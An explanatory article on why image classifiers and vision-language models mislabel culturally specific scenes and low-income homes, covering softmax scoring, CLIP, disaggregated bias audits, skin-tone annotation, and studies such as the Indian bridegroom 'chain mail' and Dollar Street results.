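# How image classifiers misread culturally specific scenes, and what bias audits test for

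## How an image gets its label, and what a bias audit measures

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one or more labels, each with a score. Websites use classifiers to filter uploads, and phones use them to make photo libraries searchable. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, point out that people often read the labels directly, for example as picture descriptions for blind users. Sometimes a classifier gives a harmless photograph a wrong or degrading label, such as "gun" for a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand or "chain mail" for an Indian bridegroom's clothes. One such photograph shows that the error can happen, but not how often it happens or whether it affects other people as often. A bias audit is a planned test of whether a system's errors are more frequent or more severe for some groups or places than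 for others.

### From pixels to scores

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, which give the strengths of red, green and blue. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings come from training on examples, condenses the grid into a shorter list of numbers, the feature vector. Images with similar contents tend to get similar vectors. The last step combines the vector with a separate set of weights for each label, and this gives every label a raw number. A function named softmax then turns the raw numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ labels into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

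$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Before training, the developer chooses the label set, which is the list of labels the classifier can return. The standard ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 labels. To add another, the developer has to collect labelled pictures of the new thing and train the classifier again.

Suppose a small classifier has only the labels "bucket", "barrel" and "lampshade", and is given a photograph of a West African talking drum. The raw numbers for the three labels might be 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax turns them into 66%, 24% and 10%, and the program reports a bucket. It has no way to report "none of these". Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers, so if the drum matched all three labels far worse, with raw numbers of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, the scores would still be 66%, 24% and 10%. A label can therefore score high without fitting the picture,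 as long as it fits better than the others on the list. Developers can add an "other" label, or score each label separately so that all the scores can be low, but the classifier still can't identify the drum without a label for it.

### Labels typed in by the user

Zero-shot classification does not require a fixed list of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a vision-language model, meaning one trained on images together with text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, and training adjusted both networks so that the vectors of true pairs became more alike and those of mismatched pairs less alike.

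To classify a picture, the user types in some labels. The text network turns each label into a vector $t_k$, the image network turns the picture into a vector $v$, and the program computes the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Softmax does the rest:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

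The temperature $\tau$, a number set during training, controls how far small differences in similarity spread the scores apart. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.20 become scores of 88%, 12% and under 1%, so a label can score high even when it is a mediocre match and barely better than the others.

The wording of a label also affects accuracy. "Boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete, and "crane" a bird or a machine. Writing "A photo of a" before each label raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%, and averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5%.

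The user of such a system can add "talking drum" as a label. If nobody does, softmax still divides 100% of the probability among the labels supplied. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Evaluating CLIP* that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result", and in their tests, adding a single label changed the results a good deal.

In chat-type vision-language models, an image network, often CLIP's own, turns the picture into vectors. A language model then uses these and the user's question to generate an answer word by word. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), Zhang, Unell and colleagues tested ten such models with and without a list of labels in the question. Even with the list, a model could give an answer that wasn't on it, so they counted an answer as right if it contained the correct name.

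The chat models of 2024 were bad at classifying images. On ImageNet, with the labels supplied, the best of them, GPT-4, named 60.6% of the pictures correctly, against 79.2% for the best CLIP-type model. The models still contained the visual information. A simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the internal vectors of LLaVA, an open model, reached 77.1%, while LLaVA's own answers never got above 47.6%. The models had lacked training examples that tied pictures to names, and the gap closed once the researchers supplied them. Those accuracy figures are out of date, but an auditor of a chat model still gets sentences instead of a column of scores. The answer may be "I'm not sure" or a paragraph of interpretation, and the auditor has to decide what in it counts as a label.

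### Top labels and thresholds

The simplest way to turn a column of scores into a result is to keep only the highest-scoring label, called the top-1 label. A top-5 test counts the system as right if the correct label is among the five highest. CLIP's best model scored 76.2% on ImageNet by the top-1 rule and 95% by the top-5 rule, so the correct label ranked second to fifth for nearly one picture in five.

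Many products instead show, or act on, every label whose score passes a chosen threshold. A low threshold misses fewer correct labels but lets through more wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues ran photographs of members of the US Congress through CLIP with a list of 300 occupations. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An audit of top-1 labels would have missed this. But a product with a 4% threshold would never have shown those words, so to describe what users see, an audit has to use the product's own threshold.

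### Three kinds of error

A recognition error occurs when a classifier names the wrong object or scene. For example, it might label the pestle "baseball bat" in a photo of a woman in Accra pounding cassava in a mortar. A harmful label degrades or accuses the person shown. An example would be the label "burglar" on a photo of a man searching his pockets for his key outside his own front door at night.

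In a judgement error, the system correctly identifies what is in the image but gives the scene a meaning it doesn't have in its own culture. For example, a filter might be given a picture of a haka, the Māori chant and dance, at a school graduation in New Zealand. It might correctly detect young men, stamping and open mouths, but label the picture "threatening behaviour".

Real cases can belong to more than one kind. Katzman and colleagues give the example of the label "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes, which they class as demeaning. The word is not an insult in itself, and someone might defend it as roughly accurate, but it reduces a solemn tradition to fancy dress. Because their scheme sorts errors by their effect on a group's standing, it also covers erasure, where the right label never appears. A label set that has words for Christian objects but lacks "menorah" erases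 Judaism in this sense, even if the system applies its existing labels accurately.

Auditors need different methods to find different kinds of error. They can find recognition errors by comparing the labels with known correct answers. To search for harmful labels, they first need a list of which words degrade which people, and Katzman and colleagues think a complete list is probably impossible. If a judgement error involves no misidentified object or offensive word, someone who knows the occasion has to look at the picture to find it.

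### How a good average hides a gap

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) deliberately avoid the word "audit". They note that in other industries it means an official examination with agreed parties and duties, which usually covers procedures and documents as well as results. Researchers who test image systems often use the word more loosely. They typically carry out a disaggregated evaluation, which reports error rates separately for each group instead of one average. Barocas and colleagues show why this is needed with an example of 100 test cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%.

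Gaps are rarely that obvious. Audits can look for smaller ones in the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless images that a system wrongly flags. If an auditor runs a hypothetical filter for violent images on 10,000 photographs that human reviewers have found harmless, every flag is a false positive.

| | Harmless images | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 9,000 | 90 | 1.0% |
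| Group B | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 170 | 1.7% |

The developer can truthfully announce that the filter lets 98.3% of harmless pictures through, even though members of group B lose about one harmless picture in twelve. The two groups' false alarm rates differ by 7 percentage points, and group B's rate is 8 times the other group's. An audit should report both the difference and the ratio, because one can change while the other stays the same. If a stricter threshold brought the rates down to 0.1% and 0.8%, the ratio would still be 8, but group B would have seven more false alarms than the other group per thousand harmless pictures, down from seventy more.

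A flag rate is less precise when it is based on fewer pictures. Two flags among 25 pictures and 80 among 1,000 both give a rate of 8%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 25% for the first and about 6.5% to 10% for the second. Dividing a dataset into narrow groups can quickly leave too few pictures in each for a precise rate. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs that Sony AI built for bias testing. Dividing it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone yields 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group.

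Even a solid gap between groups may have a mundane cause, such as group B's pictures being darker or showing people from further away. Barocas and colleagues reserve the term "confirmatory" for evaluations that account for every factor of this sort, and they regard most of the well-known ones as exploratory. Xiang and colleagues ran into this problem with programs that detect people in photographs, which did better for people with darker skin on FHIBE but for people with lighter skin on *FACET* (2023), another benchmark. They traced the problem for one detector to how much of the body was visible, and found no significant difference by skin tone among pictures that showed most of it. Counterfactual tests, which compare two images meant to differ in only one feature, are designed to rule out such causes from the start.

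### Skin tone, ancestry and guesses at race

To report errors by group, an auditor has to know which group each person in a photograph belongs to, and photographs from the internet seldom come with that information. Many audits therefore record skin tone, which a labeller can at least try to judge from the picture.

The older tool is the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick created to study sunburn, according to *Skin Deep* (2023). It began with four types based on skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn, according to Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. Types V and VI came later, to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage, and critics still find the six types skewed toward lighter skin. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that the scale also handles differences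 in hue poorly.

Ellis Monk, a Harvard scholar of social perception and inequality, designed the ten-tone Monk scale to cover a wider range of skin tones, and Google released it in 2022. Labellers choose the colour sample that best matches the person's skin. Light and shadow change how skin looks, so *FACET* gives each picture to three labellers and lets each pick several tones.

Schumann and colleagues tested how well this works with 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. Labellers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana gave 25 ratings per picture. For all but one of the 19 people, the median rating was within one step of Monk's own. But ratings differed systematically between regions. In a smaller trial, photographers in India rated one person at tones 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States rated the same person at 5 to 7. The researchers advise collecting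 ten ratings for a difficult picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

Apparent skin tone is how light or dark a person looks in a particular picture. Self-reported ancestry is the person's own account of where their family comes from. A labeller's guess at race is a stranger's opinion, and societies draw racial boundaries differently. Xiang and colleagues warn that such guesses can entrench stereotypes and undermine test results, so they asked the people in the photographs instead. Their questionnaire, in the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), let people select several regions of ancestry and asked separately about their natural skin tone and the tone apparent in the picture.

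Raters' perceptions of race can still affect an audit that records only skin tone. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured the skin of four Black and four White people with a colorimeter, an instrument that reads colour under standard light. About 1,500 raters then judged skin tone from photographs of them. At the same measured lightness, raters of all races placed the Black subjects about two steps darker on a ten-step scale. The lightness values in the image files showed no such difference between the groups. The study used only eight faces, but the effect was large. On the Monk scale it matched a lightness difference of 17.6 units, compared with a full range of about 40 among volunteers in a companion study. An audit that finds more errors at darker labelled tones may therefore be measuring the effect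 of perceived race as well as skin colour.

Skin tone is also a poor substitute for ancestry. When Xiang and colleagues grouped people by both, they found much larger gaps in performance than when they used either alone, though dividing people into smaller groups tends to widen the largest gap anyway.

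## Indian wedding photographs classified as chain mail

Auditors can also sort photographs by country of origin. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) did this in *No Classification without Representation* for ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections that developers often use to train image classifiers. They then used photographs of people from India and other countries to test two classifiers, one trained on each collection. The ImageNet classifier tended to label Indian bridegrooms "chain mail".

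### Where the training photographs came from

In late 2011 the full ImageNet collection had 14 million images. The standard benchmark, a 2012 selection from that collection, has about 1.2 million images and 1,000 labels. Open Images dates from 2016 and lists the web addresses of about 9 million images. ImageNet gives each image one label, while Open Images can give an image several from a list of 6,012.

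Shankar and colleagues inferred each picture's country from clues such as its web address and the text around it. This worked for roughly 2 million Open Images pictures and for a smaller share of ImageNet.

| Share of the located pictures | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | about 45% | over 32% |
| China | 1% | 1% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images pictures whose origin could be located. In *Design AI so that it's fair*, a comment in *Nature*, Zou and Schiebinger (2018) pointed out that China and India have 36% of the world's population. They also wrote that more than 45% of ImageNet's data comes from the United States, but that figure covers only the pictures that Shankar and colleagues could locate. If American pictures were easier to locate than others, the true share is lower.

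The country counts cover the full set of 14 million images, but the classifier in the test learned from the smaller selection, which has about 1,200 pictures per label. The counts also don't show how many of ImageNet's bridegrooms were Indian. If every label in the selection had the same mix of countries as the full set, the classifier would have learned "bridegroom" from about 540 American pictures and 25 Indian ones.

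### Bridegrooms from Hyderabad

To collect test pictures, the researchers asked crowdworkers in Hyderabad to search the web for images that matched particular labels and showed a community the workers identified with. Spot checks confirmed that the bridegroom pictures showed traditions common in India. The workers had trouble finding suitable images for some labels, such as "Captain America" and the baseball position "infielder".

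The ImageNet classifier was likely to label these bridegrooms "chain mail". It labeled other pictures as cloth, an academic gown or a vestment (a priest's robe). ImageNet's 1,000 labels include the correct one, "groom, bridegroom". Metallic embroidery on a wedding coat may resemble linked metal rings, but the study did not test that explanation. It also did not report how many photographs received each wrong label.

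Instead, Shankar and colleagues compared log-likelihoods. The log-likelihood of a picture is the natural logarithm of the score that the classifier gives to the correct label:

$$\ell = \ln p_{\text{bridegroom}}$$

A score of 90% for the correct label gives a log-likelihood of −0.1, a score of 1% gives −4.6, and a score of 0.01% gives −9.2. A top-1 count would treat the last two pictures as the same failure, but the log-likelihood shows that the classifier was much further from the right answer on the last. Log-likelihood is not an error rate, though, because a bridegroom whose correct label scores 30% has a fairly low log-likelihood and is still classified correctly if every other label scores less.

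Both classifiers gave the label "bridegroom" much lower log-likelihoods for the Hyderabad bridegrooms than for those in the standard test sets, so the problem was not limited to one image collection. The Open Images classifier showed a similar gap for "woman", a label that ImageNet doesn't have.

The researchers also gathered web pictures from 15 countries, using location data and the labels of another classifier, similar to Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. They compared scores for pictures of bridegrooms, butchers, greengrocers and police officers. Scores for American bridegrooms clustered at the high end. Scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread much more evenly, so the classifier recognised some with confidence and others hardly at all. Some categories had similar scores across countries, which Shankar and colleagues took as a sign that the training data represented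 those categories better, though the people in them may also look more alike across countries.

### The highlighted faces

To find out which parts of the pictures had influenced the wrong labels, the researchers made saliency maps. A saliency map marks each pixel by how strongly a label's score reacts to a small change in that pixel. For a picture $x$ and a label with raw number $z_k$, the basic version is the size of the gradient:

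$$M_k(x) = \left|\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right|$$

Such maps tend to be speckled, so Shankar and colleagues used a method similar to SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several copies of the picture, each with random noise added. To their surprise, the map highlighted the person's face rather than the clothes in every case they examined, even though most of the wrong labels named clothing.

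The maps show that the score was sensitive to the face, but they can't establish whether the classifier reacted to the men's skin colour. A beard, a particular skin tone or the mere presence of a face could all produce the same bright patch. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as the difference between where a model focuses and what it perceives there. Perhaps many training pictures of chain mail showed people wearing it, in which case a face above a glittering garment would have counted in favour of that label.

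The highlighting may also be partly caused by the explanation method. According to *Feature salience* (2026), visually prominent features drive this type of explanation, whether or not they are informative for the task. The face is usually prominent in a wedding portrait. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's settings. It still recommends these methods for debugging and a first look in an audit.

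The study does not report a more direct test, which would have been to cover or replace the face, leave the clothes unchanged, and check whether "chain mail" remained the top label.

### Test photographs chosen with the help of classifiers

Shankar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that image classifiers helped select their test photographs. The workers in Hyderabad found pictures through web search, which relies partly on classifiers, and a classifier selected the pictures for the 15-country comparison. If those tools failed to recognise a bridegroom, his photograph was left out of the test. The remaining pictures may have been easier to classify, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

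But the selection could also have exaggerated the gap. If the selecting classifier was less accurate in Ethiopia, it may have labeled some wedding guests as "bridegrooms". Low bridegroom scores for those guests would be correct but would have counted against the classifier under test. The researchers describe spot checks of the Hyderabad pictures but none of the pictures from the 15 countries. The Hyderabad comparison is therefore the safer evidence, although it covers only one city's workers.

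### A bride labelled "performance art"

Zou and Schiebinger brought the finding to a wider audience with a different example. They wrote that algorithms label an American bride dressed in white "bride", "dress", "woman" and "wedding", but a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". They cite the 2017 study, which discusses bridegrooms and doesn't include this example. The ImageNet classifier in that study also couldn't have produced "performance art", which is not among its 1,000 labels.

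The example probably came from other work at Google. In December 2018, VentureBeat's *Google's Inclusive Images Competition spurs development of less biased image classification AI* reported on a talk by Pallavi Baljekar of Google Brain, Google's machine learning research group. Baljekar showed a photograph of a white bride that a classifier had labelled "dress", "women", "wedding" and "bride". For a photograph of a bride of Asian descent in ethnic dress, the labels included "clothing", "event" and "performance art", and the classifier missed the person. Google had published similar examples that September in *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* (Doshi, 2018), where a classifier trained on Open Images did not properly apply wedding labels to photographs of wedding traditions from different parts of the world.

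The example in *Nature* is credible, but the citation is wrong. Its caption also says that algorithms trained on biased data "often" recognise only the white bride, but a single pair of photographs can't show how often this happens.

The labels "clothing" and "event" are correct but omit the wedding. "Performance art" misrepresents the marriage as a show, much like the "costume" label that Katzman and colleagues class as demeaning. More training data from the same regions wouldn't necessarily fix either problem. In the competition Google ran to encourage better classifiers, four of the five best entries detected a person in Baljekar's pictures but still did not return "bride".

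### Editing the description of a wedding

A CLIP user can add the label "wedding" by typing it, but which images match the word depends on the pictures and texts in the training data. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) found that CLIP mainly recognised Western "white weddings", named for the bride's dress. Their test set had ten photographs from each of four traditions: West African, Chinese, Japanese and North Indian. Most came from Flickr, but they found no suitable West African pictures there and used Google Images instead. They then added "wedding" to ImageNet's 1,000 labels and removed "bridegroom", which overlapped with it.

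Menon and Vondrick's method compares a picture with a list of visible features, called descriptors, instead of a label alone. The language model GPT-3 writes the list. CLIP then measures how well the picture matches each descriptor, in a phrase such as "wedding, which has a groom wearing a tuxedo". If the list for category $k$ has $n$ descriptors, and $m_1, \dots, m_n$ are their matches with the picture, the category's score is the average match:

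$$S_k = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}$$

The category with the highest average wins.

At first this method had much the same bias as ordinary CLIP, because GPT-3 mostly described the groom as wearing a tuxedo. But a person could now read and change the faulty assumption. Menon and Vondrick wrote an alternative list for each of the four traditions, replacing the tuxedo with clothing such as a dashiki for West Africa or a kimono for Japan. The program scored the original list and the four new ones separately, and chose "wedding" if any of the five scored higher than every other category.

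Suppose a photograph of a Japanese couple has an average match of 0.22 with the original wedding list, 0.24 with the best rival category and 0.26 with the Japanese wedding list. The classifier assigns the photograph to the rival category before the edit and to "wedding" after it. If the rival is "kimono", which is also an ImageNet label, a top-1 test would count that label as an error even though the photograph shows a kimono.

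Classification with the edited lists was significantly more accurate than CLIP on the four traditions, and Menon and Vondrick describe the result as a partial fix. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test used ten photographs per tradition. Even eight correct answers out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 94%. The new lists also covered exactly the traditions in the test, so someone who knew what to include would have to write another list for Ethiopian weddings, for example.

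The edit may also have made the classifier more likely to label other scenes as weddings, because "wedding" now had five chances to be chosen and every other category had one. The test set contained only weddings, so it couldn't show how often the edited classifier would make this mistake, for example by labeling a photograph of a man in a kimono at a tea ceremony as a wedding.

*Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024) tests a more general version of the idea on photographs of everyday objects. The method adds either the country's name or descriptions of how the object looks there to the text that CLIP compares with the picture. One version of CLIP gained up to 5.4 percentage points for Africa and 2.6 for Asia. This spares an editor from writing every list by hand, but it requires knowing where the photograph was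 taken.

### Ceremonies in tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also tested models with questions about weddings, and *Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) found more correct answers for Western scenes than for others. Image generators have a similar leaning. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) tested prompts about weddings, holidays and funerals and found that most of the results, and in some cases all of them, had Western settings.

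A caption can describe more than a fixed label, but it can still omit the occasion. *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage* (Yotolembah, Yudistira and Setyawan, 2026) tested several older captioning models on traditional Indonesian clothing. One model, BLIP, described a couple in wedding dress from Aceh, in northern Sumatra, as "a couple in matching red outfits posing for a photo", but it correctly identified Javanese wedding clothes in another picture. Five annotators with relevant knowledge rated the captions for 80 pictures from eight provinces, and gave BLIP an average of 3.1 out of 5 for cultural accuracy. A system that the researchers had trained on captions from other Indonesian provinces scored 4.4. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, since BLIP had received no such training.

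In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025), Yu, Chu and colleagues chose festivals with fire, which can look alike in photographs. They showed nine vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, 77 pictures of festivals and emergencies and asked them to name the event. GPT-4o correctly identified Burning Man, the American desert festival, every time. All nine models scored 0% on Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, and none scored above 15% on the Iranian festival Sadeh. However, the researchers also reproduce an answer in which GPT-4o correctly names Huobajie, which conflicts with the reported 0%.

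Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a Western bias in the training data, but how famous each festival is may explain it better. No model scored above 10% on Samhuinn, a Scottish festival, while GPT-4o reached 43% on Inti Raymi in Peru. Some models also mistook a fire emergency for a festival. The question made that mistake more likely by asking which "cultural event or tradition" the picture showed, wording the researchers chose deliberately as a stress test. Even so, each model got at least seven of the ten emergencies right.

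Newer models have since replaced all nine, and none of these tests reused the Hyderabad photographs. Naming a ceremony is also easier than knowing its rules. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on whether pictured behaviour fitted local customs, and the best model judged both pictures correctly in only 25.3% of pairs.

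## Household objects and rooms photographed in low-income homes

Classifiers also make more mistakes with ordinary things such as soap, stoves and beds when the photograph comes from a poor household. Most of the evidence comes from Dollar Street, a photo collection by the nonprofit Gapminder. Gapminder's photographers visited homes around the world and took pictures of everyday objects, rooms and activities so viewers could compare how people live at different incomes. Each picture comes with the name of its subject, the country and the household's monthly income. Gapminder calculates the income from what the household reports consuming and earning, and adjusts it for household size and local prices. A later version has 38,479 pictures from 63 countries, with incomes from $27 to $19,671 a month.

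### Soap in Nepal and in Britain

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook used Dollar Street to test commercial image classifiers. They took 20,455 pictures in 117 categories, leaving out abstract categories such as "most loved item". In February 2019 they ran the pictures through Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, IBM Watson and a sixth classifier trained only on public data.

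Each service has its own label set, so a correct label may be worded differently from Dollar Street's. DeVries and colleagues therefore asked people to judge whether any of a service's top five labels for each picture matched Dollar Street's name for the object. These judges all lived in the United States, which the researchers thought had little effect, based on looking at examples.

All six systems did worse on pictures from poorer homes. On average, accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500 (it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points). The gap between countries was larger, with accuracy 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. A classifier that Facebook used internally showed a similar pattern across countries.

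Five commercial services all labelled a photo of soap from a Nepalese household living on $288 a month as "food". Azure also returned "cheese" and "bread", and Amazon returned "burger". For a photo of soap from a British household living on $1,890 a month, the labels included "sink", "faucet" and "bathroom accessory".

The services did not do very well on the British picture either. Only Watson mentioned soap, listing "soap dispenser" last, after "gas tank" and "storage tank". But most of the other services placed the picture in a bathroom. Someone searching a photo library for bathroom items would probably find the British soap, while the Nepalese soap would appear in searches for meals.

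### The object or its surroundings

The feature vector covers the whole photograph, so a sink behind the soap also affects the scores. If most training pictures of soap include a sink or tiles, the classifier can learn to use them as evidence for "soap". That evidence is missing from a photograph of soap kept in a bowl in the yard.

DeVries and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The object itself may look different, as dish soap does from country to country, or a familiar object may appear in an unfamiliar place, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They arrived at both by looking at examples and did not measure how much each contributed. A direct test would be to photograph the same bar of soap in a low-income home and a high-income one.

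Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, came closer to measuring it. Their annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same kind of object. For each picture they marked what set it apart, choosing from 16 features such as texture, background and lighting. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each feature:

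$$R = \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{feature})}{P(\text{feature})}$$

A ratio of 0 means the feature is as common among misclassified pictures as among all pictures, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. For CLIP's errors on low-income homes, texture had the highest ratio, 1.7. Partly hidden objects and dark lighting also stood out. For sofas in Africa, the ratio for texture was 7.2. Background mattered more for African bathrooms (1.1) and showers (1.2), although the background is much of what a picture of a bathroom is meant to show.

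These results favour the first explanation for furniture, but texture can't account for most of the gap. CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones, and annotators marked texture on only 10.2% of the low-income pictures (against 2.0% of the high-income ones). The researchers also tested a classifier trained to rely less on texture. On the low-income pictures marked for texture, its accuracy was 29.3%, compared with 25.2% for the ordinary version, so texture probably does cause some of the errors.

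The method is also partly circular. The "typical" pictures were mostly the ones that another classifier had recognised most confidently, so the annotators were to some extent marking how a picture differed from what classifiers already handled well.

### Searching for pictures in English

Most public image collections began with a list of English nouns. The developers searched the web for pictures tagged with each word, so a photograph with only a Hindi tag had little chance of getting in. Objects without an English name were never on the list. The missing pictures would have shown objects such as Indian spice tins, as well as the kitchens around them.

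DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for words such as "wedding" and "spices" in English and Hindi, and the searches returned visibly different pictures. Their paper includes only a handful of the results, so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) later tested the effect of language on a much larger scale in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion pairs of images and texts from the web without filtering by language. English made up 35% of the data and Hindi less than 0.3%. When they raised seven languages that were rare in the data, including Hindi and Swahili, to 1% each, the model did better on tests of cultural diversity and about as well as before on English ones.

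They also examined quality filters, which developers use to discard pictures whose captions don't seem to fit. Models trained on filtered English data did worse on the cultural tests than a model trained on a random English sample of the same size. One of the filters used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its picture. If CLIP fails to recognise a clay stove, such a filter may discard a correctly captioned picture of one, leaving fewer examples to train the next model.

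### Homes labelled "slum" and "jail cell"

A poor home can also receive a harmful label. *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) tested six neural networks that labeled photographs of homes using the 365 labels of Places, a standard collection of scenes. The researchers used 1,193 Dollar Street pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, 118,690 pictures from Airbnb listings in 219 countries and territories, and another 795,856 from listings across the United States. None of the pictures contained people, so faces can't have influenced the labels, though they may have in the pictures of bridegrooms.

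The three networks trained entirely on Places put the right label first for 53% to 55% of the pictures in the standard test, but for only 21% to 33% of the Dollar Street rooms. Greene and colleagues then picked out nine labels that are plainly unsuitable for someone's home:

- burial chamber, catacomb, cemetery and mausoleum
- junkyard, landfill and ruin
- jail cell and slum

The top five labels for 27% of the Dollar Street pictures included at least one of these. Five labels drawn at random from the list of 365 would include one of them about 12% of the time. A product might never show the lower-ranked labels, but the count still allows a fair comparison between rich and poor homes.

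To separate the effects of family income and country, the researchers fitted a statistical model. For picture $i$ and network $j$, with $p_{ij}$ as the probability of an offensive label, it has roughly this form:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{income}_i) + \beta_{\text{country}} + u_i + v_j$$

The country term depends on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The term $u_i$ accounts for pictures that are hard to classify, and $v_j$ accounts for networks that give more offensive labels in general. The estimate for $\beta_1$ was −0.90, so offensive labels became less likely as income rose. At the same family income, the odds of an offensive label were about 4.5 times as high in the least developed group of countries as in the most developed.

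Such labels were rare in the American Airbnb pictures, at 1.4%, but more common in lower-income counties. Airbnb hosts choose and tidy the rooms they photograph, which may explain part of the difference from Dollar Street.

Greene and colleagues also gave the pictures to GPT-4V, a chat model from OpenAI, and asked it to name the place. On Dollar Street, its results varied strongly with the country's level of development.

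| Development of the country | Correct | Offensive | Vague |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 43% | 3% | 37% |
| Medium | 56% | 2% | 34% |
| High | 79% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Very high | 91% | 0% | 5% |

The vague answers were words such as "room" or "dwelling". GPT-4V may have used them when its confidence was low, or OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving offence. If the researchers counted vague answers as wrong, those answers could account for 32 of the 48 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. A vague answer is less offensive than "jail cell", but it doesn't help a blind user who asks which room a picture shows.

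On the international Airbnb pictures, GPT-4V was right for 79% of those from the least developed countries and 82% of those from the most developed, a difference that could be due to chance. It gave none of the Airbnb pictures an offensive label. Its problems with Dollar Street photos therefore seem to result more from the poverty of the household than from that of the country.

The study also used CLIP to compare each picture with 20 positive words, such as "joy", and 20 negative ones, such as "filth". CLIP associated the negative words more with pictures of poorer homes. The researchers call this implicit bias, but one of the negative words was "poverty", which accurately describes some of these homes.

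### Whether newer models narrowed the gap

For several years the gap in percentage points did not shrink. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models, from older networks to large versions of CLIP. In straight-line fits across these models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with an average of 1.44 extra points on three standard tests that use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in odd positions, but only 0.53 extra points on Dollar Street.

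Accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European pictures as on African ones, a difference that the average hid. The gap between the two continents more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, and was 17.0 percentage points for the best CLIP model. Part of that increase occurred because the weakest models got almost everything wrong on both continents, which left little room for a gap and made them look fair. But the newer models still brought more benefit to European homes.

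Adding more data from the web has not solved the problem. Wang and colleagues trained models on 1 billion and on 100 billion different image-text pairs, using the same amount of computation for each. With the larger dataset, their largest model's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 34.1% on homes below $200 a month and from 64.5% to 66.1% on homes above $1,998. The gap barely changed, from 32.2 to 32.1 points. The researchers write that larger datasets reduce such disparities overall, but on Dollar Street only the smallest of their three models showed a clear reduction, from 32.5 to 29.0 points.

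*DINOv3* (2025) reports slow progress for a series of models trained on images without captions. The last two columns below are calculated from its accuracy figures.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 23.1 | 3.4 |
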